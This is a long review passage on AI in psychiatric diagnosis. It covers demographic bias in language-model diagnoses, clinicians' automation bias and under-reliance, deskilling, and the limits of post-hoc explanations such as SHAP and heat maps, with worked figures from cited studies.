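With real patients, it is hard to tell whether a tool treats two groups differently or whether the groups have different symptoms. Researchers can test a language model for differences in treatment by keeping the symptoms the same and changing only the description of the patient. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, using 1,152 invented cases and ten models. Half the cases clearly met the criteria for anorexia nervosa, and the other half could have suggested either anorexia or depression. Each case opened by stating the patient's gender, ethnicity, age group, income, fluency in English and whether they lived in a city.

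In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latino and Latina patients and 25% of White patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients, 25% of White patients and 16% of Black patients. All ten models were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White patients.

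In McCalla and colleagues' study, Black patients received a diagnosis of depression 2.5 times as often as White patients. The paper says they were over six times more likely to receive it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. A 2.5-fold difference is still a very large effect for a few words that should not have changed the diagnosis.

The study cannot show which patients received the worse answer, because the ambiguous cases had no correct diagnosis. In the example McCalla and colleagues print, the patient has lost weight and appetite after a stressful event, has become withdrawn and denies being preoccupied with food. Depression may be the better diagnosis for that patient, in which case the models gave White patients the worse answer.

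The models diagnosed depression in none of the 720 answers about White women, which implies that they diagnosed it in about half of those about White men. A split this complete is surprising from ten models that otherwise agreed only moderately (kappa 0.41), so it is worth confirming that the case texts were identical. Other researchers can do this because McCalla and colleagues have published the texts.

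Most of the models were also old or cheap, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and each had to give one diagnosis without explanation. A current model that listed several possibilities might mention both depression and anorexia for every patient. Morgado describes another study in which changing the patient's race worsened four language models' treatment advice but had comparatively little effect on their diagnoses. The two findings are compatible if that study used clear cases, because McCalla and colleagues found no difference in clear cases. Tests that use only textbook cases could therefore miss the problem.

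### How an unchanged average can hide harm

Suppose a depression screening tool detects 80% of depressed patients, and the supplier then releases an update. Of every 1,000 depressed patients, 900 speak the country's main language at home and 100 do not. The update raises detection to 82% in the larger group but lowers it to 62% in the smaller one.

| Depressed patients | Missed before the update | Missed after the update |
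|---|---|---|
| 900 who speak the main language at home | 180 | 162 |
| 100 who speak another language at home | 20 | 38 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

The tool's overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it now misses almost twice as many people in the smaller group. An ordinary validation study would probably not detect this. In a study of 1,000 primary care patients, about 80 would have depression, and only eight of those would belong to the smaller group. On average, the tool would find about five of the eight instead of six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

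Separate results for each group would still miss errors that the tool shares with its reference standard. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* reports that doctors in the United States diagnose schizophrenia two to four times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Some researchers attribute part of the gap to doctors mistaking depression or the effects of trauma for schizophrenia. A model trained on hospital records will learn to repeat these mistakes. If developers then test it against the same kind of records, it can appear equally accurate for both groups. To find these errors, researchers would need to reassess the patients, for example through structured interviews by clinicians who have not seen the earlier diagnoses.

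### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Recruiting a wider range of patients is the most general remedy. It adds examples of patients the training data would otherwise lack, and it lets researchers measure accuracy in each group. However, it is expensive because every new participant needs a reference diagnosis, and it works only if the data contain a usable sign of the illness. Rai and colleagues saw no improvement when they trained a model on Black participants' posts. For those patients, a different source of information, such as a private interview, might work better than more posts.

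Local recalibration takes fewer resources. A clinician assesses some of the clinic's own patients, and the clinic adjusts the tool's probabilities or threshold to match. This can correct for a different prevalence, or for a model that rates everyone too high. Recalibration improved the accuracy of the language models in Lin's study, but it does not change the order in which a tool ranks patients, so it cannot correct the ranking if the tool places many well people above ill ones.

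Testing the tool can also take more assessments than expected. A primary care practice where 8% of patients are depressed would have to interview about 500 people to see how the tool scores 40 depressed patients. Interviewing only the patients the tool flagged would take less time, but it would not show which depressed patients the tool misses.

Retraining can also change the ranking, and the schizophrenia scans show that it may not require new diagnoses. Unlabelled data can help when only the appearance of the data has changed, but not when doctors at the new site use a different concept of the illness. A program adapted to British patients without British diagnoses would still have diagnosed schizophrenia in the American way. The retrained model may also be worse than the old one for some groups, as in the example of the update, so the clinic has to test it again.

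Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the example of the update, the supplier could lower the threshold for patients who speak another language at home until the tool again detected 80% of those who are depressed, as it does in other patients. But the tool is worse at telling ill from well in this group, so the lower threshold also produces more false alarms. If specificity had been 80% in both groups, and the scores of ill and well people followed bell curves of equal width, specificity in this group would fall to about 62%, and false alarms per 1,000 primary care patients would rise from 184 to about 350. The extra false alarms would lead to unnecessary interviews, and perhaps unnecessary treatment.

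Group thresholds also require the clinic to record each patient's group and decide which group's threshold to use. An elderly woman who speaks Korean at home belongs to at least three groups, and the tool may never have been tested on anyone in all of them. Broad categories can also hide large differences. De Freitas points out that Black Americans vary widely in education, income, family structure and cultural identity, so one threshold for all of them could be wrong for many.

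A clinic using a language model can check for some of these problems before it has many patients. It can take a set of ambiguous cases, change only the patient's ethnicity or gender, and count how often the diagnosis changes, as McCalla and colleagues did. If the diagnosis changes, removing these details from the prompt may not solve the problem, because names and ways of speaking may still reveal a patient's background. Some background details also matter medically, such as whether a patient who has stopped eating is fasting for religious reasons.

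If a tool has not been tested on a group of patients and the clinic cannot afford to test it, a clinician can assess those patients without it. This avoids the tool's errors but does not shorten waiting times, which may already be longest for the groups that researchers have left out.

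## What clinicians do with correct and incorrect advice

When people doubt a tool's accuracy, developers usually point out that a clinician reviews its output. That review protects patients only if the clinician notices the tool's mistakes. Researchers test whether clinicians do by giving them both correct and incorrect advice and recording what they decide.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

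Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) calls them commission and omission. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the tool gave no prompt.

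A doctor could make either error with the woman who has low mood and a past manic episode. It would be an error of commission to accept the tool's suggestion of major depression even though her notes describe the ten days of mania. It would be an error of omission to never ask about mania because the tool's report leaves it out.

Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The evidence comes from breast screening rather than psychiatry. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which ten readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included far more AI errors than a screening service would see. But its readers could still check the whole image, whereas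 a doctor making a psychiatric diagnosis may have only a summary of the interview.

Under-reliance is the opposite problem, where clinicians reject correct advice. It is easy to mistake for healthy scepticism, especially in studies that measure only what clinicians say about a tool.

Clinicians can report less trust in incorrect AI advice and still accept much of it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on average than their trust in the correct ones. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations,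 and they rejected 16% of the correct ones.

A clinic whose staff say in a survey that they are wary of a tool therefore cannot assume that they will reject the tool's mistakes. Much of the research has the same weakness of relying on self-reports. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so primarily by asking people about it.

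Stated preferences can be just as misleading. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice written by AI and by experts. They could not tell the two apart and, on average, preferred the AI's advice. Yet 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* reports a similar preference for human-derived decision support in depression care. This preference may not protect against bad advice. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

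### An experiment with autism referrals

The most direct test in psychiatric diagnosis concerns autism. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ADIS, a program that compares each sentence in a child's medical notes with the seven DSM-5 criteria for autism and underlines the matches in different colours. For example, it underlines "He does not interact much with other children" as a sign of social difficulty. It then counts the criteria it has found, applies the DSM-5 rule and suggests whether the child has autism. A slider makes the matching stricter or more lenient, which can change the suggestion.

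The 21 participants were 11 clinicians who had completed their medical training and 10 trainees, some still in medical school. Each read four real cases, two with ADIS and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation, making 84 decisions in total. The researchers chose eight cases in all, including two that ADIS got wrong, and did not tell participants when it was wrong.

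| Correct decisions | Trainees | Fully trained | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ADIS | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |
| ADIS correct | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| ADIS incorrect | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

Overall, clinicians decided correctly in 57.1% of cases with ADIS and 66.7% without it. Neither this difference nor the gap between 62.5% and 40.0% was statistically significant. The only significant result for accuracy was that trainees and fully trained clinicians responded differently to wrong suggestions (p = 0.031). Trainees made the wrong decision every time ADIS was wrong, while fully trained clinicians did no worse than when it was right.

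That result depends on only ten decisions, and the two cases that ADIS got wrong may also have been harder. In one of them, three of the six clinicians without ADIS decided correctly, compared with two of the six who saw its wrong suggestion. The other four clinicians using ADIS missed the autism diagnosis even though the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating it in the child's notes.

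Clinicians' confidence did not track their accuracy. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), they averaged 1.33 with ADIS and 1.09 without it. Leroy and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Most of the increase came from the trainees, whose confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15 while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Clinicians were also about as confident when ADIS was wrong (1.40) as when it was right (1.31), so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to find the mistakes.

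Participants liked the program. Twelve of the 21 said they would use it frequently, and 19 thought most people would learn it quickly.

### How often a tool has to be right

These results can be used to estimate how accurate a tool must be before it helps on balance. Clinicians who use it do better or worse depending on how often its advice is right:

accuracy with the tool = (share right × accuracy when right) + (share wrong × accuracy when wrong)

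The tool breaks even when this equals the clinicians' unaided accuracy:

break-even share = (unaided accuracy − accuracy when wrong) / (accuracy when right − accuracy when wrong)

For all participants in the autism experiment, this gives a break-even share of (66.7 − 40.0) / (62.5 − 40.0), or 119%. A share above 100% is impossible, so on these figures even a perfect ADIS would have left the clinicians slightly worse off. For trainees alone, the break-even share is 65 / 68.75, or about 95%.

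Neither number is a sound basis for buying a tool, because both depend on very few decisions. If three more of the 32 decisions made with correct advice had been right, accuracy in that group would have been 72% and the break-even share 84%. The calculation is more useful for showing which three quantities a study has to measure. A maker that reports only its tool's accuracy has not reported any of them.

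A larger, older experiment gives a more stable estimate, although it tested treatment choices rather than diagnosis. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 US clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The clinicians' choices scored an average of 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with an incorrect one.

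The break-even share is therefore (0.357 − 0.299) / (0.384 − 0.299), or 68%. The researchers had made two-thirds of the recommendations correct, which is almost exactly that share, and clinicians scored 0.356 with the recommendations and 0.357 without them. The harm from wrong advice was statistically significant, but the benefit from correct advice was not. Clinicians' confidence hardly changed in any condition.

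### Teams that do worse than the software

If the clinicians in that experiment had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667 instead of 0.356. Following wrong advice lowered their scores much less than ignoring right advice did. Even when the software recommended the best drug, their average score rose only to 0.384, because most of them chose something else.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how reliable the advice was. A psychiatrist may also have good reasons to prefer a familiar drug that the specialists rated as fair.

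Sánchez describes a similar result with a language model in general medicine, from a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or asked GPT-4 poor questions.

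Overriding correct advice becomes a bigger problem as tools improve. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and clinicians respond to it as Choudhury and colleagues' participants did. Of every 100 recommendations, they would reject about 15 of the 90 correct ones and five of the ten incorrect ones. Their review would be worthwhile only if each error they caught mattered at least three times as much as each correct recommendation they rejected.

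That may well be true in psychiatry. A patient may lose only half an hour if a doctor rejects a correct suggestion of depression and interviews them again. But if the doctor accepts "major depression" for someone with bipolar disorder and prescribes an antidepressant alone, the drug could help to trigger mania. The participants in that study had also learned from feedback that their tool was wrong more than half the time, and they might have rejected fewer recommendations from a more accurate tool.

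Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but mostly kept to their own judgement. This is reasonable in a field where specialists are usually right, but harder to defend for diagnoses on which they often disagree.

### Who benefits

Less experienced psychiatrists appear to gain the most from language models. In *PsychBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 60 psychiatrists diagnose patients from real case records, list alternative diagnoses and recommend drugs, with and without a language model. Two senior specialists scored the answers.

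| Average score | Without the model | With the model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 junior psychiatrists | 22.85 | 26.25 | 0.013 |
| 20 intermediate psychiatrists | 26.35 | 27.9 | 0.276 |
| 20 senior psychiatrists | 29.0 | 30.2 | 0.242 |

With the model, junior psychiatrists scored about as well as intermediate ones did without it. All three groups were already good at naming the main diagnosis. The clearest diagnostic benefit was that junior and intermediate psychiatrists considered a more complete set of alternative diagnoses. For the woman with low mood, that could mean remembering to rule out bipolar disorder.

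The model could be useful in this way without being very accurate. The 16 language models that Wang and colleagues tested alone scored 49% on average for choosing the right diagnostic subtype from a list of 77. A psychiatrist can benefit from a list of possibilities even if the model's first choice is wrong. However, the study's results combine cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so they do not show how many junior psychiatrists it misled. The trainees in the autism experiment also did slightly better with correct advice. Junior clinicians may therefore have the most to gain from AI advice and also be the least able to recognise its mistakes.

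People and models can correct each other only if they make different mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. Lenz and colleagues found that clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there, while language models more often declared a symptom impossible to assess. The researchers then simulated 2,091 pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. Letting either a language model or a board-certified psychiatrist settle the disagreements gave more accurate results than picking one of the two clinicians at random. No clinician saw the model's rating in the simulation, so it shows what a pair could gain by following the model, but not whether they would follow it.

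Results elsewhere in medicine are mostly favourable. Strong and colleagues found that 121 of their 140 studies reported positive results for people working with AI, though the outcomes ranged from accuracy to whether staff liked the software. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from the same year in which clinicians using language models did better on average than clinicians alone. The size of the benefit varied, and the meta-analyses found a substantial risk that the underlying studies were biased or that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

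### Whether anyone sees the advice

In all these experiments, the researchers put the advice in front of the clinician and asked for a decision. In a busy clinic, the clinician may not look at the advice. A randomised trial of suicide-risk alerts shows how much looking at it depends on the design of the screen.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. The clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, a model used the medical record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimated risk was at least 2%, the system randomly chose which alert to use. The interruptive alert opened a window that the clinician had to deal with, while the passive alert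 only added the words "elevated suicide risk score" to a panel of patient information.

Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits (42%) with the interruptive alert and 12 of 307 (4%) with the passive one. They documented an assessment in 22% of visits with the interruptive alert and 4% with the passive one. In the same clinics a year earlier, with no alert, the figure for comparable patients was 8%. The passive alert seems not to have increased assessments. A clinic that displays a tool's output in a side panel may believe it has added a safeguard even if clinicians rarely use it.

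The interruptive alert worked better, but clinicians documented no assessment after almost half of their decisions to assess a patient. Some clinicians may have talked to the patient without writing it down, and others may have clicked "yes" to close the window. The trial also cannot show that the alerts prevented harm, because neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in the following 30 days.

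Interruptions also lose their effect if there are too many, a problem known as alert fatigue. The suicide model triggered an alert of either kind in 8% of visits. The depression tool in the earlier primary care example would trigger one for about 25% of patients. Doctors who learn that most of those alerts are false may start to dismiss them unread, including the correct ones.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

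A common proposal is to have clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the tool's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this order with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

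Physicians who committed to an answer first were still sometimes swayed by bad advice. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. The questions with convincing sources may also have been harder, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

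Junior specialists in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also made their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's suggestions, and some still replaced correct diagnoses with incorrect suggestions. In a 2026 randomised trial described in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs, but physicians and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either order.

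Having clinicians judge first also leaves a record of their original answers. Without that record, Chanda and colleagues could not have counted the 23 correct answers that physicians changed to incorrect ones. A clinic that stores only the final diagnosis cannot tell whether its tool corrects mistakes or introduces them.

Showing the tool's uncertainty has had mixed results. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. Many reported better understanding or accuracy, but 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. A display of uncertainty can help only if the tool's stated confidence is lower when it is wrong. In the antidepressant experiment, the top recommendation always came with a predicted chance of 70% to 80% that the patient would stay on the drug. Good and bad recommendations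 alike had predictions in this range, so clinicians had no reason to doubt the bad ones based on those numbers. Adding explanations did not prevent the harm either.

Professional bodies mention training more often than any other remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. All could consult advice from a language model, but for half of them the advice had serious errors planted in three of six cases. That half reasoned less accurately than the other, despite the training. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so training may have reduced the harm without removing it.

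General knowledge of AI may change how often people follow advice without helping them judge when they should. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and rated the recommendations more useful, yet they chose slightly worse drugs.

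A specific warning might work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that telling students a biased AI could make mistakes reduced the bias they picked up from it. The 175 students were using the AI to help sort pictures of cells for an invented disease. But they were of first-year age and had no medical knowledge, and the answer was visible in the picture. Clinicians can know that a tool makes mistakes and still fail to recognise them. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study learned after every case whether the advice had been wrong, yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

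The case for protected time rests mostly on common sense, since none of these experiments isolated its effect. Choudhury and colleagues gave half of their participants 45 seconds per case and the rest unlimited time. Both groups accepted about 50% of the wrong advice, but they read different cases, so the result is weak evidence about time pressure. Extra time may not help much if a nurse or doctor has only a short written case and no way to get more information. In a clinic, they could use that time to question the patient or call a relative.

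Using a tool can also leave clinicians with less time to check its advice. Junior psychiatrists in the PsychBench study averaged 536 seconds per case without the language model and 293 seconds with it. If a manager responds by booking twice as many patients, the psychiatrists will have no time left to investigate a suggestion that seems wrong.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use a tool every day might become worse at working without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without it in the three months after.

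The 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The study was also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

Van Zyl argues that psychologists could lose diagnostic skill in the same way, and that trainees who start with AI might never acquire it. Both are plausible, but the evidence comes from other fields and from studies of the general public. Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from interviewing a patient. A psychiatrist who lets software take the history might still recognise mania in a written summary but get out of practice at asking about it. To detect that, researchers would have to watch psychiatrists interview patients without the software, before and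 after months of using it, and compare them with colleagues who had never used it.

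## Whether explanations make an opaque model safe to use

A tool that gives a diagnosis without reasons leaves the doctor little to check, so developers often add an explanation, such as a list of the answers that raised the patient's score. They hope that a doctor who can see why the software suggested major depression will notice when the suggestion is wrong.

### Three kinds of opacity

Users may be unable to understand a model because it is too complex, because its maker keeps it secret, or because they don't know what data went into it. Each problem has a different remedy.

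A neural network can contain millions of adjustable numbers. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that reading them would not help a doctor understand a diagnosis. A regulator would therefore achieve little by ordering the maker to publish them. The maker could build a simpler model, or a hospital could buy one from someone else, but a clinician cannot simplify the model they have.

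Secrecy is easier to remedy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, which US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its calculation is a trade secret, but the documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. A hospital can refuse to buy a model unless the maker lets it inspect the model, and a regulator can require the maker to reveal the calculation, in confidence if necessary.

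If the maker does not disclose the training data, a clinic could read every rule in a model and still not know whether the developers had compared severely ill patients with healthy volunteers. Hospitals and regulators can insist that makers describe the patients and how clinicians diagnosed them, which makers can do without releasing anyone's records. A hospital that cannot get this description can still test the tool on its own patients, which would show how well it works there but not why.

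A user may also lack the technical knowledge to understand a fully public model. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, takes this point from the researcher Jenna Burrell. Training users can help, but it cannot make the millions of numbers in a model readable.

### What an explanation shows

Some models need no separate explanation because people can see how they work. Ustun, Adler and colleagues (2017) used machine learning to produce a short screening scale for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults, which clinicians can score easily. Its specificity was 96.0% in the general population but 74.0% among patients at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, so it wrongly flagged 26% of patients without ADHD, compared with 4% of people without it in the general population. The share of flagged people who had ADHD (the positive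 predictive value) still rose from 67.3% to 82.8%, because 57.7% of the clinic's patients had the disorder. Researchers had to test the scale on patients to learn how much the false positive rate would rise in a clinic, even though its scoring was easy to understand.

For complex models, developers usually generate an explanation after the model has produced its output. A common method called SHAP divides the patient's score among the pieces of information that the model used:

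patient's score = average score + sum of the contributions

Suppose a depression tool scores people from 0 to 100, with an average of 20, and gives 62 to the woman with low mood and a past manic episode. She answered that she sleeps badly and has lost interest in things. SHAP runs the model with only some of her answers and fills in the rest from other patients. With only her answer about sleep, the average score is 30. With only her answer about interest it is 40, and with both it is 62. The points each answer adds depend on which is included first, so SHAP averages them over the two orders.

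| Points added | Sleep first | Interest first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | 10 | 22 | 16 |
| Loss of interest | 32 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 42 | 42 | 42 |

The explanation, 20 + 16 + 26 = 62, shows the doctor which answers raised the score. It cannot include mania because the tool's questions didn't cover it, so an accurate account of the model leaves out the fact that makes the diagnosis wrong. The 16 points for sleep also don't mean that sleeping better would relieve her depression, because, as Rudin stresses, such explanations describe how a model works rather than how the world works.

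Other methods follow the same idea. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex model for patients similar to the one being assessed. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

An explanation can also consist of past cases. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study with intensive care doctors, included the three past cases that had most influenced a recommendation as one of four types of explanation. A depression tool could show the doctor three earlier patients who gave similar answers to the woman's and were diagnosed with major depression, and the doctor could judge how closely they resemble her. But if an earlier doctor had missed mania in those patients too, their cases would make the wrong diagnosis look better supported.

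Language models can write out reasons for a diagnosis, often citing diagnostic criteria and quoting the patient. A doctor can compare these reasons with the transcript, which is an advantage over a list of points. However, the model produces its reasons by choosing likely words, as it does with all its text, so they are not a record of its calculation. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text does affect the answer, but so can details of the prompt that are missing from that text.

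### Why a plausible reason may not be the real one

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS scores partly by using race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race, and that its scores may differ by race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores well by using race even though COMPAS did not.

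A plausible explanation of a voice tool for depression could mislead doctors about what the tool detects. Suppose the developers recorded depressed patients in a clinic with a humming air conditioner and healthy volunteers in a quiet laboratory. The tool might learn to detect the hum. Because the depressed patients also spoke slowly, an explanation based on slow speech would fit nearly all its results, and doctors would find it convincing. In a quiet clinic, the tool would miss depressed patients however slowly they spoke. Rudin describes a real error of this kind, in which a neural network for X-rays detected the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the disease.

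Explanations of equally useful models can also differ. Hildt describes a project in which three neural networks each sorted brain scans by stage of dementia with over 82% accuracy. The explanation method LIME highlighted some brain regions for all three networks, but also others that differed between them. Each explanation could be right about its own network, but a doctor who saw only one might mistake a quirk of that network for a sign of the disease. More worryingly, Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

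Developers can test the reasons a language model gives by changing the facts it cites. If the explanation for a depression diagnosis is that the patient had lost interest in her friends, they can remove that fact and run the case again to see whether the diagnosis changes. They should also change facts that the model did not cite. In McCalla and colleagues' study of eating disorders, changing the patient's stated ethnicity altered many diagnoses. The models in that study gave no reasons, but if prompted for them, they could have cited weight loss to support either anorexia or depression without mentioning ethnicity.

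### Inspecting a model or testing it

Rudin argues that we should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation is right for 90% of patients, the doctor cannot tell which patients it is wrong for. Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but many may not know this. A doctor using a readable depression scale would see at once that it has no question about mania.

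Rudin disputes many developers' belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that already consist of meaningful items. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. She suggests banning an opaque model from high-stakes use when a readable one performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require makers of opaque models to report how well a readable one performs.

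The milder proposal would suit tools based on questionnaires. Cognoa, for example, could report how well a short points scale performs on the 64 answers that Canvas Dx uses. The proposal would be less useful for tools that analyze raw sound, and a points scale cannot conduct an interview. *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* calls for transparent models but accepts that complex ones often predict better.

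The opposing view is that proven accuracy matters more than understanding how a model works. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly how it works, because trials show that it is effective. By the same reasoning, a clinic that chose a less accurate tool because it was easier to understand would harm the patients whose illness the tool missed.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies that a clinic can demand both testing and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may differ from ordinary patients. An explanation could expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. The paper also compares AI with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the user has to understand how the equipment can fail.

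The comparison with lithium is also imperfect because lithium does not change after the trial, whereas a supplier can replace a language model overnight. Lin found that such replacements can reverse many patients' results. But this is mainly a reason to repeat the tests, because an explanation of the new model would not show how many results had changed.

A third position is that explanations are acceptable for studying a model as a whole but not for deciding about one patient. Cinà and colleagues attribute this position to Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense in a particular case and fall back on intuition. For example, if a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor may assume the software responded to the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same place.

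Cinà and colleagues answer that this applies mainly to images. In medical records, items such as a patient's glucose level have a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether they support the output. In psychiatry, this would favour explanations based on questionnaire answers over those based on brain scans or voice recordings. But a clear item can still mislead. The woman's poor sleep, for example, is misleading when it is counted towards depression and nobody asks about mania.

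Hatherley and colleagues defend imperfect explanations by pointing out that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. This understanding is useful even if the explanation is not literally true. But a psychiatrist who gives a simplified account of a diagnosis has usually met the patient, and a colleague can ask the psychiatrist what else the patient said.

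### Whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of sudden breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray.

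| AI advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the points lost to biased advice, and chance could explain that difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not make up the loss. The maps did contain a clue to the bias, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour says the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

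*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which heat maps also added little. AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not significant.

The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues gives little support to the idea that psychiatrists might do better with explanations in words. It compared three kinds of explanation with none. One listed four facts from the patient's history. Another gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The third, a placebo, said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation.

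| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

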